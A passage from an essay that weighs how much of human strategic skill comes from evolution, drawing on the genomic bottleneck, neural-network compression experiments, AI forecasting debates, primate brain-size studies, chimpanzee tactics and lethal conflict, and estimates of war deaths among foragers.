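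The low figure is far smaller than a network for one video game, but a network's size overstates how much knowledge it holds. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed the BeamRider network by a factor of about 3,570, and it still played almost perfectly from the start. The compressed network has roughly 920 numbers, or 30,000 bits, so eight networks of that size would fit into the low figure. The arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out genes holding enough strategy to matter, but it does rule out a detailed record of past conflicts unless selection came close to its theoretical maximum for millions of years.

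Estimates of the computation that evolution used are much larger, but they don't measure how much strategic knowledge it stored. They come from work on AI forecasting. In a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world, Ajeya Cotra put the total at about 10⁴¹ operations and used it as a high estimate of what it might take to train such a system. Shulman and Bostrom's range, totaled over the year they allowed for the computation, runs from about 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ operations. The human genome can hold about 6 billion bits, so Cotra's total comes to more than 10³¹ operations for each bit.

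### The genomic bottleneck

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the size of the genome with the information needed to list the brain's connections. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, so it can hold no more than about one gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells, each with more than a thousand connections. Naming the cell at the other end of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list of 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if it stored nothing else.

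Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A worm with 302 nerve cells can inherit its full wiring diagram, but a mammal's genes can only supply rules for wiring the brain. A very short rule can produce a large network. For example, "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

Rules of this kind can evidently produce quite specific behaviour. Two closely related species of deer mice dig tunnels of different length and complexity, and young raised by a mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. If genes can specify the layout of a tunnel, they could presumably specify a simple tactic, such as attacking only when one's own side is larger.

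Zador argues that selection will favour instinct over learning when learning has nothing extra to offer. Suppose one species is born with 98% of its adult ability, and another is born with 50% and takes a month to learn the rest. If both end up equally able, more of the first species will live to reproduce. Learning has an advantage when conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are. By analogy, people might inherit an interest in allies but still have to learn which neighbours keep promises.

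Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much skill can pass through a bottleneck. In their first experiment, a large network learned to recognise handwritten digits. A much smaller network, representing the genome, then learned to predict the strength of each connection from labels on the two artificial nerve cells it joined. A new large network started from these predictions and trained a little more, and the researchers repeated the cycle 500 times.

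The large network had 636,010 numbers, and the small networks that encoded it had 1,973, about 322 times fewer. A network built from this artificial genome recognised 94% of digits correctly before any training, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for a fully trained network. A network compressed by more than a thousand times still recognised 79%. When the researchers shuffled the connections of a newly built network, it did no better than guessing, so the skill lay in the pattern of connections.

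What the networks inherited helped with some new tasks but not others. A network that had inherited skill with digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from nothing, as though it had to unlearn the digits first. A deeper network for photographs did better. Its artificial genome contained 92 times fewer numbers than a full copy of the trained network, but was as good a start for learning to read house numbers. Most of the benefit seemed to come from the early layers, which probably detect general features of images. Inheriting only the last two layers slowed learning.

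The same researchers also trained a simulated cheetah to run. Without compression, it often found odd tricks, such as flipping over and sliding on its back. The compressed version ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed version ran badly at first but adapted much faster than an uncompressed copy, whose tricks no longer worked. If strategy is similar, inheriting broad tendencies would help people in new kinds of conflict more than inheriting particular tactics, which might hinder them.

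The experiment shows what a small genome can hold, but it doesn't show that natural selection would produce such a genome. After each round of training, the researchers used what the large network had learned to improve its artificial genome, but what human parents learn doesn't change their genes in this way.

### How learning can guide selection

Learned skills can still influence genes indirectly, through the Baldwin effect. Suppose a useful skill depends on twenty connections in the brain, each either on or off, and having nineteen right is no better than having none, so selection can't favor near misses. A creature whose genes fix all twenty at random has about one chance in a million of having the skill.

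Now suppose the genes can leave some connections open for the creature to set by trial and error. With ten fixed correctly and ten open, it has 1,024 combinations to try. With eleven fixed correctly, it has only 512, so it will probably find the skill sooner and benefit from it for longer. Each additional correct gene now gives a small advantage, so selection can favour it even though no parent passes on what it learned. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan used this kind of inheritance in a 1987 model, marking each open connection with a question mark.

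*How to Shift Bias* describes two stages of the effect. First, learning makes it easier for evolution to find a good solution. Then, under certain conditions, evolution replaces weak inherited biases, which leave most of the behavior to be learned, with strong ones that amount to instinct.

For strategy, the second stage may often stop partway. A mouse can keep digging the same kind of burrow because soil does not adapt to its digging, but human opponents notice a fixed response and exploit it. Selection might therefore fix the parts of strategy that are useful against any opponent, such as attention to who is allied with whom, and leave the choice of move open.

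Selection may also produce good learners that are not yet good performers, as it seemed to with the evolved networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. Each network trained briefly before selection, but the next generation inherited only its starting settings, not what it had learned. After thousands of generations, the networks could learn the task about ten times as fast.

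Shuvaev and colleagues found nearly the opposite: their networks performed well from the start but learned no faster than others. The results are compatible because Shuvaev and colleagues selected networks for their ability at birth, while the later experiment selected them for their ability after some learning. Humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, and they lead raids only after years of it. If selection acted on human strategy, it would therefore have tended to favour fast learners.

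The later experiment is weak support. The journal eLife rated the work useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer of *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* asked what would happen if networks trained and received random changes without selection. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement selection caused. The networks also evolved on only one task, so they may have become ready for that task without becoming better learners in general. Another reviewer suspected that the results depended heavily on settings such as the length of training, and noted that only three networks seeded each new generation.

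### Knowledge or a way of learning

Lifetime learning is much faster than natural selection. Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, supposes that a brain makes two small changes a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one change in that time. Most animals lose everything they have learned when they die, but humans can teach some of it to their children. Pope calculates that if even one ten-thousandth survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

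This treats half a second of learning and a whole generation of selection as steps of equal size. The limit on selection from Hledík and colleagues, about 600 bits per generation, allows a fairer comparison. If each of the 1.2 billion changes in the brain adds just one bit, Pope's fraction of one ten-thousandth gives 120,000 bits, or 200 times as much. Both the one bit and Pope's fraction are guesses. But the comparison uses the highest plausible rate for selection and only one person's learning, so culture probably remains well ahead even if both guesses are too generous.

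Pope was responding to writers who expect AI systems to gain abilities suddenly, as humans did once culture took off. He argues that humans made this jump because they stopped losing what each generation had learned, and that AI development has no equivalent change. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that human history is still some evidence about AI. If civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress, he says, it would be crazy not to change our expectations at all. He also thinks AI systems that help train other AI systems would be doing much what humans did when they began to teach one another.

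Pope replied that an event is evidence for a general law only if it would have been less likely without the law. He thinks the human takeoff would have happened anyway, because culture suddenly preserved what brains had long been learning.

The same reasoning applies to strategy. If culture and lifetime learning are enough to explain how humans came to dominate other species, human dominance is no evidence that genes hold much strategic knowledge. The evolutionary rejoinder would then have to rely on culture for most of the training it claims humans had. Mowshowitz is probably right that the human case is evidence about AI, since his imagined history would have made a sudden jump look less likely. But the outcome of that dispute doesn't affect how much strategic knowledge genes hold.

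The same question comes up in a debate about why AI systems need so much data. Some researchers, including Andrej Karpathy, compare evolution to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. On this view, a child learns from few examples because evolution has already done the pretraining. Patel disagrees in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. He also says the genome is 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes, and concludes that genes cannot contain anything like a pretrained model.

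Patel's figure apparently allows a byte for each letter of DNA, but two bits are enough. This correction brings the total below Zador's one gigabyte and makes Patel's argument slightly stronger. The compression experiments weaken the argument, because a terabyte compressed 3,570 times, as the BeamRider network was, would take up about 280 megabytes and fit easily into the genome. There is no evidence that a language model would still work after that much compression, but size alone does not prove that genes hold little knowledge.

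Patel's other argument is harder to answer. An educated adult can learn another programming language without extensive teaching, but a pretrained model still needs a great many examples to learn a new skill. If evolution had given people only a stock of facts, pretraining should have closed most of that gap. Patel thinks that evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that people acquire the equivalent of a model's parameters during their lives. This closely resembles the training of the Quake agents, in which selection adjusted the rewards and the agents learned to play.

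Sutskever suggested a way to tell the two kinds of inheritance apart. People may see and walk well because evolution prepared them for it, so those skills are weak evidence of how good they are at learning. But when people learn quickly and reliably in a field too new for evolution to have prepared them, such as mathematics or programming, that points to a better way of learning rather than prior knowledge. The Decoder reports his view that humans lack enormous amounts of prior knowledge and rely on continual learning instead.

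The test cannot show much about where the oldest strategic skills come from. People have presumably needed to form alliances, judge threats and divide spoils for as long as they have lived in groups. If they are good at these things, they may have inherited the skill or learned it in childhood, and both explanations predict the same success.

Go is a better case, since it is only a few thousand years old and its results are beyond dispute. Professionals need far fewer games than AlphaGo Zero did, which suggests, by Sutskever's test, that humans learn better. But professionals also learn from earlier players. Showing that human learning itself is better would require a person who mastered Go from the rules alone.

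Nuclear deterrence is also new, but it depends partly on making threats believable, which people have long had to do, for example to warn off thieves. They may have inherited feelings that help with this, but they are very unlikely to have inherited any preparation for weapons that could destroy both sides within an hour. Nuclear weapons have existed for about three generations. Even the high rate allows only about 1,800 bits of genetic change in that time, across all traits, and there is no sign that people who misunderstand deterrence have fewer children.

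If leaders have nonetheless become good at deterrence, that would be evidence of powerful learning under Sutskever's test. But it is hard to tell whether they have. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 may be due to skill, ordinary fear or luck, and a single history is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

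## Comparisons between humans and other animals

Nobody can rerun human evolution, but researchers can compare humans with other animals, which have also competed with their own kind for a very long time. These comparisons give some idea of whether competition between minds produces strategic intelligence, and whether a long history of conflict is enough to make a species dominant.

### Rivals that keep getting cleverer

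The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 for the social intelligence hypothesis, which holds that primates became clever mainly because they had to deal with one another. Apes can solve difficult puzzles in a laboratory, but finding food in a forest rarely seems to demand that much thought, so he looked for harder problems in their social lives. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's collection *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988) put more emphasis on competition. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) lists the skills involved: manipulating others, avoiding manipulation, and forming alliances against rivals.

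Competition of this kind could start an arms race, because an animal that becomes cleverer makes life harder for its rivals, while a task such as cracking a nut stays just as hard. In self-play, too, the opponent improves as the player does. If the hypothesis is right, human ancestors went through a slow version of self-play against living opponents, which is good support for the claim that evolution trained human strategic skill.

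### Fruit, company and brain size

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from Robin Dunbar, who in 1992 compared the neocortex ratios of primate species. This ratio is the size of the neocortex (a region associated with memory, learning and processing information) divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Species that live in larger groups tended to have higher ratios, while the share of fruit in their diet seemed to make no difference. One plausible reason is that the number of relationships grows much faster than the number of members, since five animals form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225.

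Alex DeCasien recounts in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that she believed the social hypothesis as a student. Then she noticed that two studies, by Schillaci in 2006 and by Shultz and Dunbar in 2007, contradicted each other. Monogamous species had the largest brains in one study, while species in which both sexes have several mates had the largest in the other. Both studies were presented as support for the hypothesis, but their disagreement should perhaps have raised doubts about it sooner.

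*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used a much larger sample of species than earlier studies and controlled for body size and how closely the species are related. It found that diet predicted brain size, but several measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. Fruit grows in scattered places, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so eating it may require a better memory and more flexible behaviour. Fruit also provides more of the energy a large brain uses than leaves do.

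*Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that whether brain size was linked to diet or social life depended on the measure used. Social life was associated with absolute brain size and with the size of the neocortex, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022), a reply to the diet-only result, concludes that both matter. Their relative importance may also differ between parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* compares the distance a species travels each day, a proxy for how hard food is to find, with its population density, a proxy for how demanding its social life is. The two mattered about equally for the size of the frontal pole,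 at the very front of the brain, but density mattered much less for the brain as a whole.

Correlations like these cannot show whether larger brains or larger groups came first. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that brains might have grown for some other reason and then made larger groups possible. They add that the human brain expanded in a single lineage, for reasons that other primates need not share. Group size is also a poor measure of how much training animals could have had from conflict, because a large group may be peaceful, or so strong that its neighbours leave it alone.

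### A model of what made the brain grow

González-Forero and Gardner tried to identify the causes of human brain size by building a mathematical model of a population of females. Each female gets energy by meeting challenges, and her genes determine how much of it goes to her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body at each age. A larger brain can learn and remember more skills, which bring in more energy, but it also takes more energy to grow and maintain. The researchers based the brain's energy needs on real measurements and varied the mix of challenges until the model's adults had human-sized brains and bodies.

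| Type of challenge | Example | Share in the best fit for modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | About 60% |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | About 30% |
| Competitive, between groups | Two individuals outsmarting two others | About 10% |
| Competitive, between individuals | One individual outsmarting another | About 0% |

These figures are shares of the challenges that individuals face, so they don't mean that competition between groups produced a tenth of the human brain. In this model, only the ecological challenges made the brain larger. Cooperation made it smaller, because someone with a clever partner can manage with a smaller brain. Competition between groups also tended to reduce brain size, probably because teammates rely on each other in the same way.

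Arms races did occur in the model, but they did not produce stable human-sized brains. When large-brained competitors were common, energy became so hard to obtain that reproducing early was more advantageous than growing a better brain. Brain size then rose and fell in cycles or collapsed. AlphaZero's opponents also kept improving, but AlphaZero did not have to obtain its own energy.

One critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Can simulating evolution on a computer explain our enormous brains?* (2018) thought the results fitted a "socio-ecological" brain better than a purely ecological one. That seems fair, because 40% of the challenges in the best fit are social.

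A more important limitation here is that the model gives every individual the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, however badly she does in contests. Competition can reduce her energy but never kill her. The model also leaves out males, who do most of the killing among chimpanzees. It is therefore evidence against the idea that outwitting rivals for food enlarged the brain, but it provides very little evidence about selection through deadly fighting.

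In 2024 González-Forero extended the work from the end point of evolution to the route it took. His model in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage. In the run that leads to modern humans, the adult brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. Let b(a) be average brain size at age a, and τ evolutionary time. Then

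db(a)/dτ = ι Σ L(a, j) s(j)

where the sum runs over all ages j. The term s(j) is the gain in fitness from having more mature ovarian follicles, and so more offspring, at age j. L(a, j) measures how far the mutations that enlarge the brain at age a also add follicles at age j, and ι measures the supply of new mutations. If every L is zero, the brain stays as it is. But when food is hard to get and learning keeps paying off, L is positive for later ages, so selection for fertility later in life enlarges the brain as well.

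González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the large brain a by-product of this selection, but it is still useful in the model, because skills bring in the energy that grows the follicles. The fitness formula has no separate term for cleverness, though González-Forero says that someone could add one. He has shown that human-sized brains can evolve without it. He suspects that learning continued to benefit humans because they could draw on knowledge that others had accumulated.

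Even if food drove most of the growth in brain size, competition could have shaped what the brain does. DeCasien suggests that the human brain may first have grown because technical innovation was useful, and that people later put the same abilities to social use. For example, the ability to plan a route to fruit that will ripen next month could presumably also be used to plan an ambush.

### Apes and toddlers

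In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared skills directly, instead of inferring them from brain size, by giving chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children the same set of tests. The physical tests included keeping track of a hidden reward and choosing a suitable tool, and the social tests included copying a demonstrated solution and following someone's gaze. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tests and much better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that these skills develop before children surpass other apes in general intelligence.

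The main objection is that the children and apes grew up differently. The children lived with their families, among adults who pointed at things and showed them what to do, while the apes lived in sanctuaries and many had lost their mothers. A human also gave every test, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species. Some of the difference may therefore come from experience, but the experiment cannot show how much. A fairer comparison would need either children raised like the apes, which would be unethical, or apes raised in human homes, which researchers have done with only a few.

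The result fits the idea that selection made humans good learners more than good strategists. But the tests rewarded cooperation with a helpful adult, a skill that a species could have acquired by raising young together, hunting in groups or fighting its neighbours.

### Chimpanzees in competitive games

Chimpanzees can do better than people at competitive tasks. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), two chimpanzees sat at touch screens and each pressed left or right. The Matcher won food if both pressed the same side, and the Mismatcher won food if they pressed different sides. At first, neither knew what its opponent could win.

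Game theory predicts how often each should press each side at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose a match on the left pays the Matcher a pieces of food and a match on the right pays b. If the Mismatcher presses right with probability q, the Matcher can expect (1 − q)a from pressing left and qb from pressing right. If one of these were larger, the Matcher would always choose that side, and the Mismatcher would avoid it. Play can settle down only where they are equal, which is at

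q = a/(a + b)

If the Matcher's reward for a left-hand match is three times the reward for a right-hand one, the Mismatcher should press right 75% of the time. Oddly, a change in the Matcher's rewards should change only the Mismatcher's behaviour, so the Matcher should still press each side half the time.

The chimpanzees played very close to equilibrium. In three games with different rewards, theory predicted that Mismatchers would press right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, and they did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. People played only the third game, in one group in Japan and another in Bossou, Guinea. Their choices were about 13 percentage points from equilibrium on average, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees had far more trials, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only the first 400. The chimpanzees also seemed to adjust more to what their opponents had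 just done, though that analysis left out a quarter of their sessions, in which they had kept pressing one side.

Martin and colleagues discuss several reasons for caution. Each chimpanzee pair was a mother and her child, while the people were strangers, although relatives ought to compete less, which would take the chimpanzees further from equilibrium. The chimpanzees may also have had more practice with touch screens. The people could not talk, so they went without an ability that is probably central to human strategy.

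One possible explanation is the cognitive tradeoff hypothesis, which proposes that human ancestors lost some skill at tracking patterns as their brains made room for language. Practice might also matter, since young chimpanzees keep wrestling and chasing each other, while human children shift towards cooperative play between the ages of two and four. Martin and colleagues compare border patrols to the third game, the Inspection game, so wild chimpanzees may practise something similar as adults. Chimpanzees can also respond to competition by being more generous. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two chimpanzees made rival offers to a third, who could accept only one, and the offers rose over the trials.

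Playing close to equilibrium does not necessarily make a player good at winning, because exploiting an opponent who presses left too often earns more than sticking to the equilibrium. No chimpanzee played against a human, so we do not know which would have won. The chimpanzees also learned the game under conditions much like a simulator's, with hundreds of quick, low-stakes trials and an immediate score. Selection may have given them the ability to adjust so well, but the experiment cannot show that conflict among their ancestors was the cause.

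### Killing at the border

Field observers can measure exposure to conflict directly by counting deaths. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that, in nine communities, fighting between groups killed 69 to 287 chimpanzees per 100,000 each year. At a constant rate, that would mean a 2% to 8% chance of dying this way over thirty years. These rates are similar to those for human foragers and subsistence farmers, but the similarity does not show that our common ancestor fought as much. As *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* cautions, the resemblance could be inherited or could have arisen separately in each lineage.

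Some researchers doubt that killing among chimpanzees is natural. The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson argued in a 2023 book that human interference causes it, for example through feeding or the loss of forest. Michael Wilson and colleagues had tested this idea in 2014 by comparing killings across many study sites. Human disturbance did little to explain which communities killed most, but communities with more males and denser populations tended to kill more. They concluded that the attacks are an evolved strategy for gaining territory, food and mates when the risk to the attackers is low. Their comparison is better evidence of exposure to lethal conflict than the record from any single forest. It is weaker evidence of selection, because attacks that appear to benefit the attackers may not have left them with more descendants.

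*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) supplied some of the missing evidence on whether chimpanzees reproduce more successfully after killing neighbours and taking their territory. Between 1998 and 2008, chimpanzees of the Ngogo community in Uganda killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in one area to the northeast. In 2009 the community moved into that area, expanding its territory by 22%. Its females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. An infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. At the later rates, a female who lived to 50 could expect 7.4 of her offspring to reach the age of three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates.

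Those are very large gains, and fruit trees had not become more productive in the meantime. But they come from a single before-and-after comparison in one community, with small numbers. Infants' risk of death was an estimated 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, but the data are consistent with anything from 1.5 to about 21 times.

The skill that such gains favour may be fairly simple. John Mitani, who has studied the Ngogo chimpanzees for decades, explains in Popular Science's *Chimpanzees’ brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom* that 10 to 20 of them often take part in a killing. They find a lone neighbour and attack together, without weapons. Success seems to depend on turning up in large numbers and recognising when the odds are good. The rewards were also poorly targeted. Males of the community fathered all of its infants, and a male who hung back on patrol could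 gain as much from the new territory as the one who led it. This is the credit assignment problem again, made harder because the credit goes to the whole group.

Then the Ngogo community itself split. Several adult males who may have held it together died in 2014, the Western and Central chimpanzees began to avoid each other in 2015, and by 2018 they were separate groups. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) records 24 attacks by one group on the other over the next seven years, which killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. In Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, Aaron Sandel says more attacks followed in 2025 and 2026, though elsewhere he cautions against calling the conflict a civil war.

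After the largest known chimpanzee community split, members of the smaller group killed members of the larger one. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) reports 83 chimpanzees in the Western group, which carried out the killings, and 107 in the Central group. Group size alone therefore does not determine which side prevails, and how members act together may matter a good deal. However, these totals include females and young, so the attackers may still have outnumbered their victims on each occasion. One split also cannot show what selection usually favours, since genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee groups divide permanently only about once in 500 years.

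The best evidence of tactics comes from the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire. Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts*, followed two neighbouring groups at the same time for three years. When chimpanzees crossed a high hill near the border, they stopped 58% of the time on their way out and 25% of the time on their way back towards the centre of their territory. They tended to rest on these hills instead of feeding or moving on, and chimpanzees hear more when resting. Dense forest hides rivals from view, but their calls and drumming carry for more than a kilometre.

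The chimpanzees' movements after these stops were mostly consistent with their having listened for rivals. After a stop on a hill 250 metres above sea level, they advanced 40% of the time if the other group was 500 metres away and 60% of the time if it was three kilometres away. After stops on low ground, distance made no difference. This difference in the effect of distance between hills and low ground narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The chimpanzees were also more likely to advance when they outnumbered their rivals, but hills did not seem to help them judge numbers. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, small parties were no more likely than large ones to stop and listen.

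Lemoine and colleagues find other reasons for stopping, such as sunbathing or looking for fruit trees, less likely because the hilltops are overgrown and there are easier places to sit in the sun. Their study shows that chimpanzees act as good tacticians would, but not how they came to do so. The researchers did not test whether groups that use hills lose fewer members or raise more young, or try to find out whether a young chimpanzee inherits the habit or learns it by following its elders.

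### Tactics without culture

Ant warfare appears to be a product of evolution rather than tradition. Colonies of many species fight their neighbours over territory. Slave-making ants raid the nests of other species and carry off the pupae, which grow up to work for the raiders. Honeypot ants hold displays at their borders, in which workers from both colonies stand tall and push at each other with few injuries. If one side is much weaker, the other may invade its nest. Ants can learn some things, such as a route to food, but there is no sign that colonies pass down ways of fighting. Most workers leave no offspring, so selection has to act on their behaviour through the survival and reproduction of the colony.

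Selection can find a sensible strategy even if no animal understands it. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* cites the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals meet over something worth V. A hawk always fights, and a dove displays but gives way to a hawk. Two doves share the prize on average, while two hawks fight until one wins V and the other suffers an injury that costs C. If a fraction p of the population are hawks, the average results are

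hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

dove: (1 − p)V/2

When the harm from an injury (C) is greater than the value of the prize (V), hawks and doves do equally well if the proportion of hawks (p) is V/C. If the prize is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 10, selection will hold the population at 20% hawks, because doves do better and spread when there are more hawks than that, and hawks do when there are fewer.

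An animal in that population earns 0.8 per contest on average, compared with 1 in a population of doves. Selection has brought each animal to the best available reply to the others, but they are all worse off than if none fought. The population will stay there however many more generations of conflict follow. Self-play in Go kept producing stronger players partly because Go has an enormous number of strategies left to discover, whereas these animals have only two. Real ants and chimpanzees have more than two, but probably far fewer than humans, who can invent new weapons and sign treaties.

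That may be partly why so much fighting has led to so little. Chimpanzees have been through roughly as many generations of natural selection as humans since the two split from a common ancestor. Ants have been evolving for far longer than apes have existed. Neither controls other species in anything like the way humans do. According to the forum essay, lions and leopards quite often kill chimpanzees, which are surely the cleverer animals.

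The comparison is a problem for the sceptical reading because chimpanzees may have had a comparable amount of training, although nobody knows how long they have been fighting in this way. A long period of conflict is not enough to produce human strategic skill, but it could still have been necessary. Perhaps humans' ancestors fought more, or perhaps a species learns much from fighting only if it can keep the lessons, as humans do through culture.

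The replacement reading has the same difficulty. Ants and chimpanzees have had real outcomes to learn from for millions of years, yet they have got only as far as raids and, in chimpanzees, stopping on hilltops to check for rivals. Anyone who expects an AI system to become a great strategist by learning from the world has to explain what the system would have that these animals lacked.

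## Fighting in prehistoric and small-scale societies

Chimpanzees and ants show that a long history of fighting is not enough to produce great strategists. The evolutionary rejoinder still depends on human ancestors having fought, and on skilful fighters having left more descendants than clumsy ones. Glowacki's *Myths About the Evolution of War* describes a dispute over the first condition, between researchers who think war is very old and probably influenced human evolution and those who think it developed recently. Deaths leave traces in bones and in people's memories, so there is some evidence of how often people fought, but skill is much harder to detect.

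### The share of deaths due to war

In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), the economist Samuel Bowles made one of the most influential estimates of the share of deaths caused by war. He collected 15 archaeological figures and eight from descriptions of recent peoples, nearly all of whom lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. He counted as war any event in which several members of one group tried to injure someone from another, so an ambush that killed one man would qualify. War caused about 14% of deaths on average in both sets, but the range was wide.

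| People or place | Date | Share of adult deaths due to war |
|---|---|---|
| Jebel Sahaba, Nubia | 14,000–12,000 years ago | 46% |
| Ache, Paraguay | Before contact in about 1970 | 30% |
| British Columbia, 30 sites | 5,500–334 years ago | 23% |
| Murngin, northern Australia | 1910–1930 | 21% |
| Tiwi, northern Australia | 1893–1903 | 10% |
| Southern California, 28 sites | 5,500–628 years ago | 6% |
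| Anbara, northern Australia | 1940–1960 | 4% |
| Gobero, Niger | 16,000–8,200 years ago | 0% |

These figures could be too high or too low. Archaeologists may be more eager to publish skeletons with wounds than those without, and they cannot always tell a raid from a murder within the group. But many weapons can kill without marking bone. When US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds during the Indian Wars, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

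Bowles finds indirect evidence of frequent killing in the fact that the human population hardly grew between 120,000 and 20,000 years ago. Forager populations living in peace can grow by more than 2% a year, fast enough to double every 35 years. Frequent killing would help explain the difference, though famine and disease could too.

All these figures come from roughly the last 20,000 years. At 25 years each, that is about 800 generations, or a third of 1% of those since the split from chimpanzees. Older fossils provide much less evidence. *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene* notes that injuries are fairly common on human remains from the Middle and Upper Pleistocene (very roughly the last 800,000 years before farming), but that most had healed. The claim that human ancestors fought for millions of years therefore rests mainly on comparisons with chimpanzees.

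### Mobile bands and settled foragers

Other researchers have found little war in similar societies. Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, studied 21 societies of hunter-gatherers who live in small groups and often move camp. They drew the societies from a standard sample of world cultures to avoid picking examples that suited them, and searched the earliest good descriptions of each society for every killing.

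They found 148 lethal events, half of which arose from personal matters such as jealousy, insults or stolen honey. In the 135 cases with clear information, 55% involved one killer and one victim. Fifty events were disputes between groups, and only two of those were about borders or resources. In ten of the societies, no killing involved more than one killer, and three of these societies had no killings.

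Fry and Söderberg had expected something like this because mobile bands have no leader who can order others to fight and little property worth stealing. People also have relatives in neighbouring bands, and those who quarrel can move apart.

One people, the Tiwi of northern Australia, accounted for 69 of the 148 lethal events and 38 of the 50 that arose from disputes between groups. Without the Tiwi, the share of lethal events that arose between groups falls from 34% to 15%.

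Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, objected that Fry and Söderberg had measured war's share of killings, whereas he wanted to know its share of all deaths. If ten of every 100 deaths are due to raids and 20 to murder, war causes only a third of the killings but 10% of all deaths, which may be enough to affect evolution. Fry and Söderberg also did not relate the number of killings to the number of people at risk, so their totals cannot show how dangerous life was.

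The Tiwi are the only people in both sets of data on living societies, and they show how much the choice of societies matters. Fry and Söderberg treat them as exceptionally violent, but war caused a smaller share of deaths among them than the average in Bowles's data. Leaving them out therefore makes foragers look more peaceful in Fry and Söderberg's study and more warlike in Bowles's. Bowles also lists the Tiwi as settled, while Fry and Söderberg list them as mobile.

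Bowles mainly objects that the sample leaves out settled foragers. He argues that before farmers took the best land, many hunter-gatherers lived for long periods beside rivers and coasts, with plenty of food to defend. Among the fishing peoples of British Columbia, for example, war caused 23% of deaths. If mobile bands have good reasons to be peaceful, settled groups that lack those reasons should be more violent, and a fair sample would include them.

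He also points out that all 21 societies were at least formally under the authority of a state, which would have tried to stop raids. They lived in a fairly stable climate, whereas sudden climate changes during the Pleistocene probably forced strangers into contact when food was short.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. If two men kill someone from another group out of jealousy, Fry and Söderberg see a personal dispute, while Bowles sees a small war because the motive makes no difference to who survives. Fry and Söderberg also criticise Bowles for including indigenous people killed by armed ranchers and settlers. Bowles replies that such conflicts with outsiders affect only two of his 23 figures, and that removing them lowers the average from 14% to 13%.

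Bowles seems right that a sample of only mobile bands poorly represents late prehistory. But nobody knows what proportion of human ancestors were settled, and settled life is unlikely to have been common for most of the time since the split from chimpanzees. His average may therefore be reasonably accurate for the last few hundred generations but overstate how much war earlier ancestors experienced.

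### Wounds at Jebel Sahaba and Nataruk

Bowles's highest figure came from the cemetery at Jebel Sahaba in the Nile valley, which is at least 13,400 years old. After its excavation in the 1960s, many writers cited it as the earliest evidence of organised war. In *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021) re-examined the bones of 61 people under a microscope and found 106 previously unrecorded marks of injury or damage.

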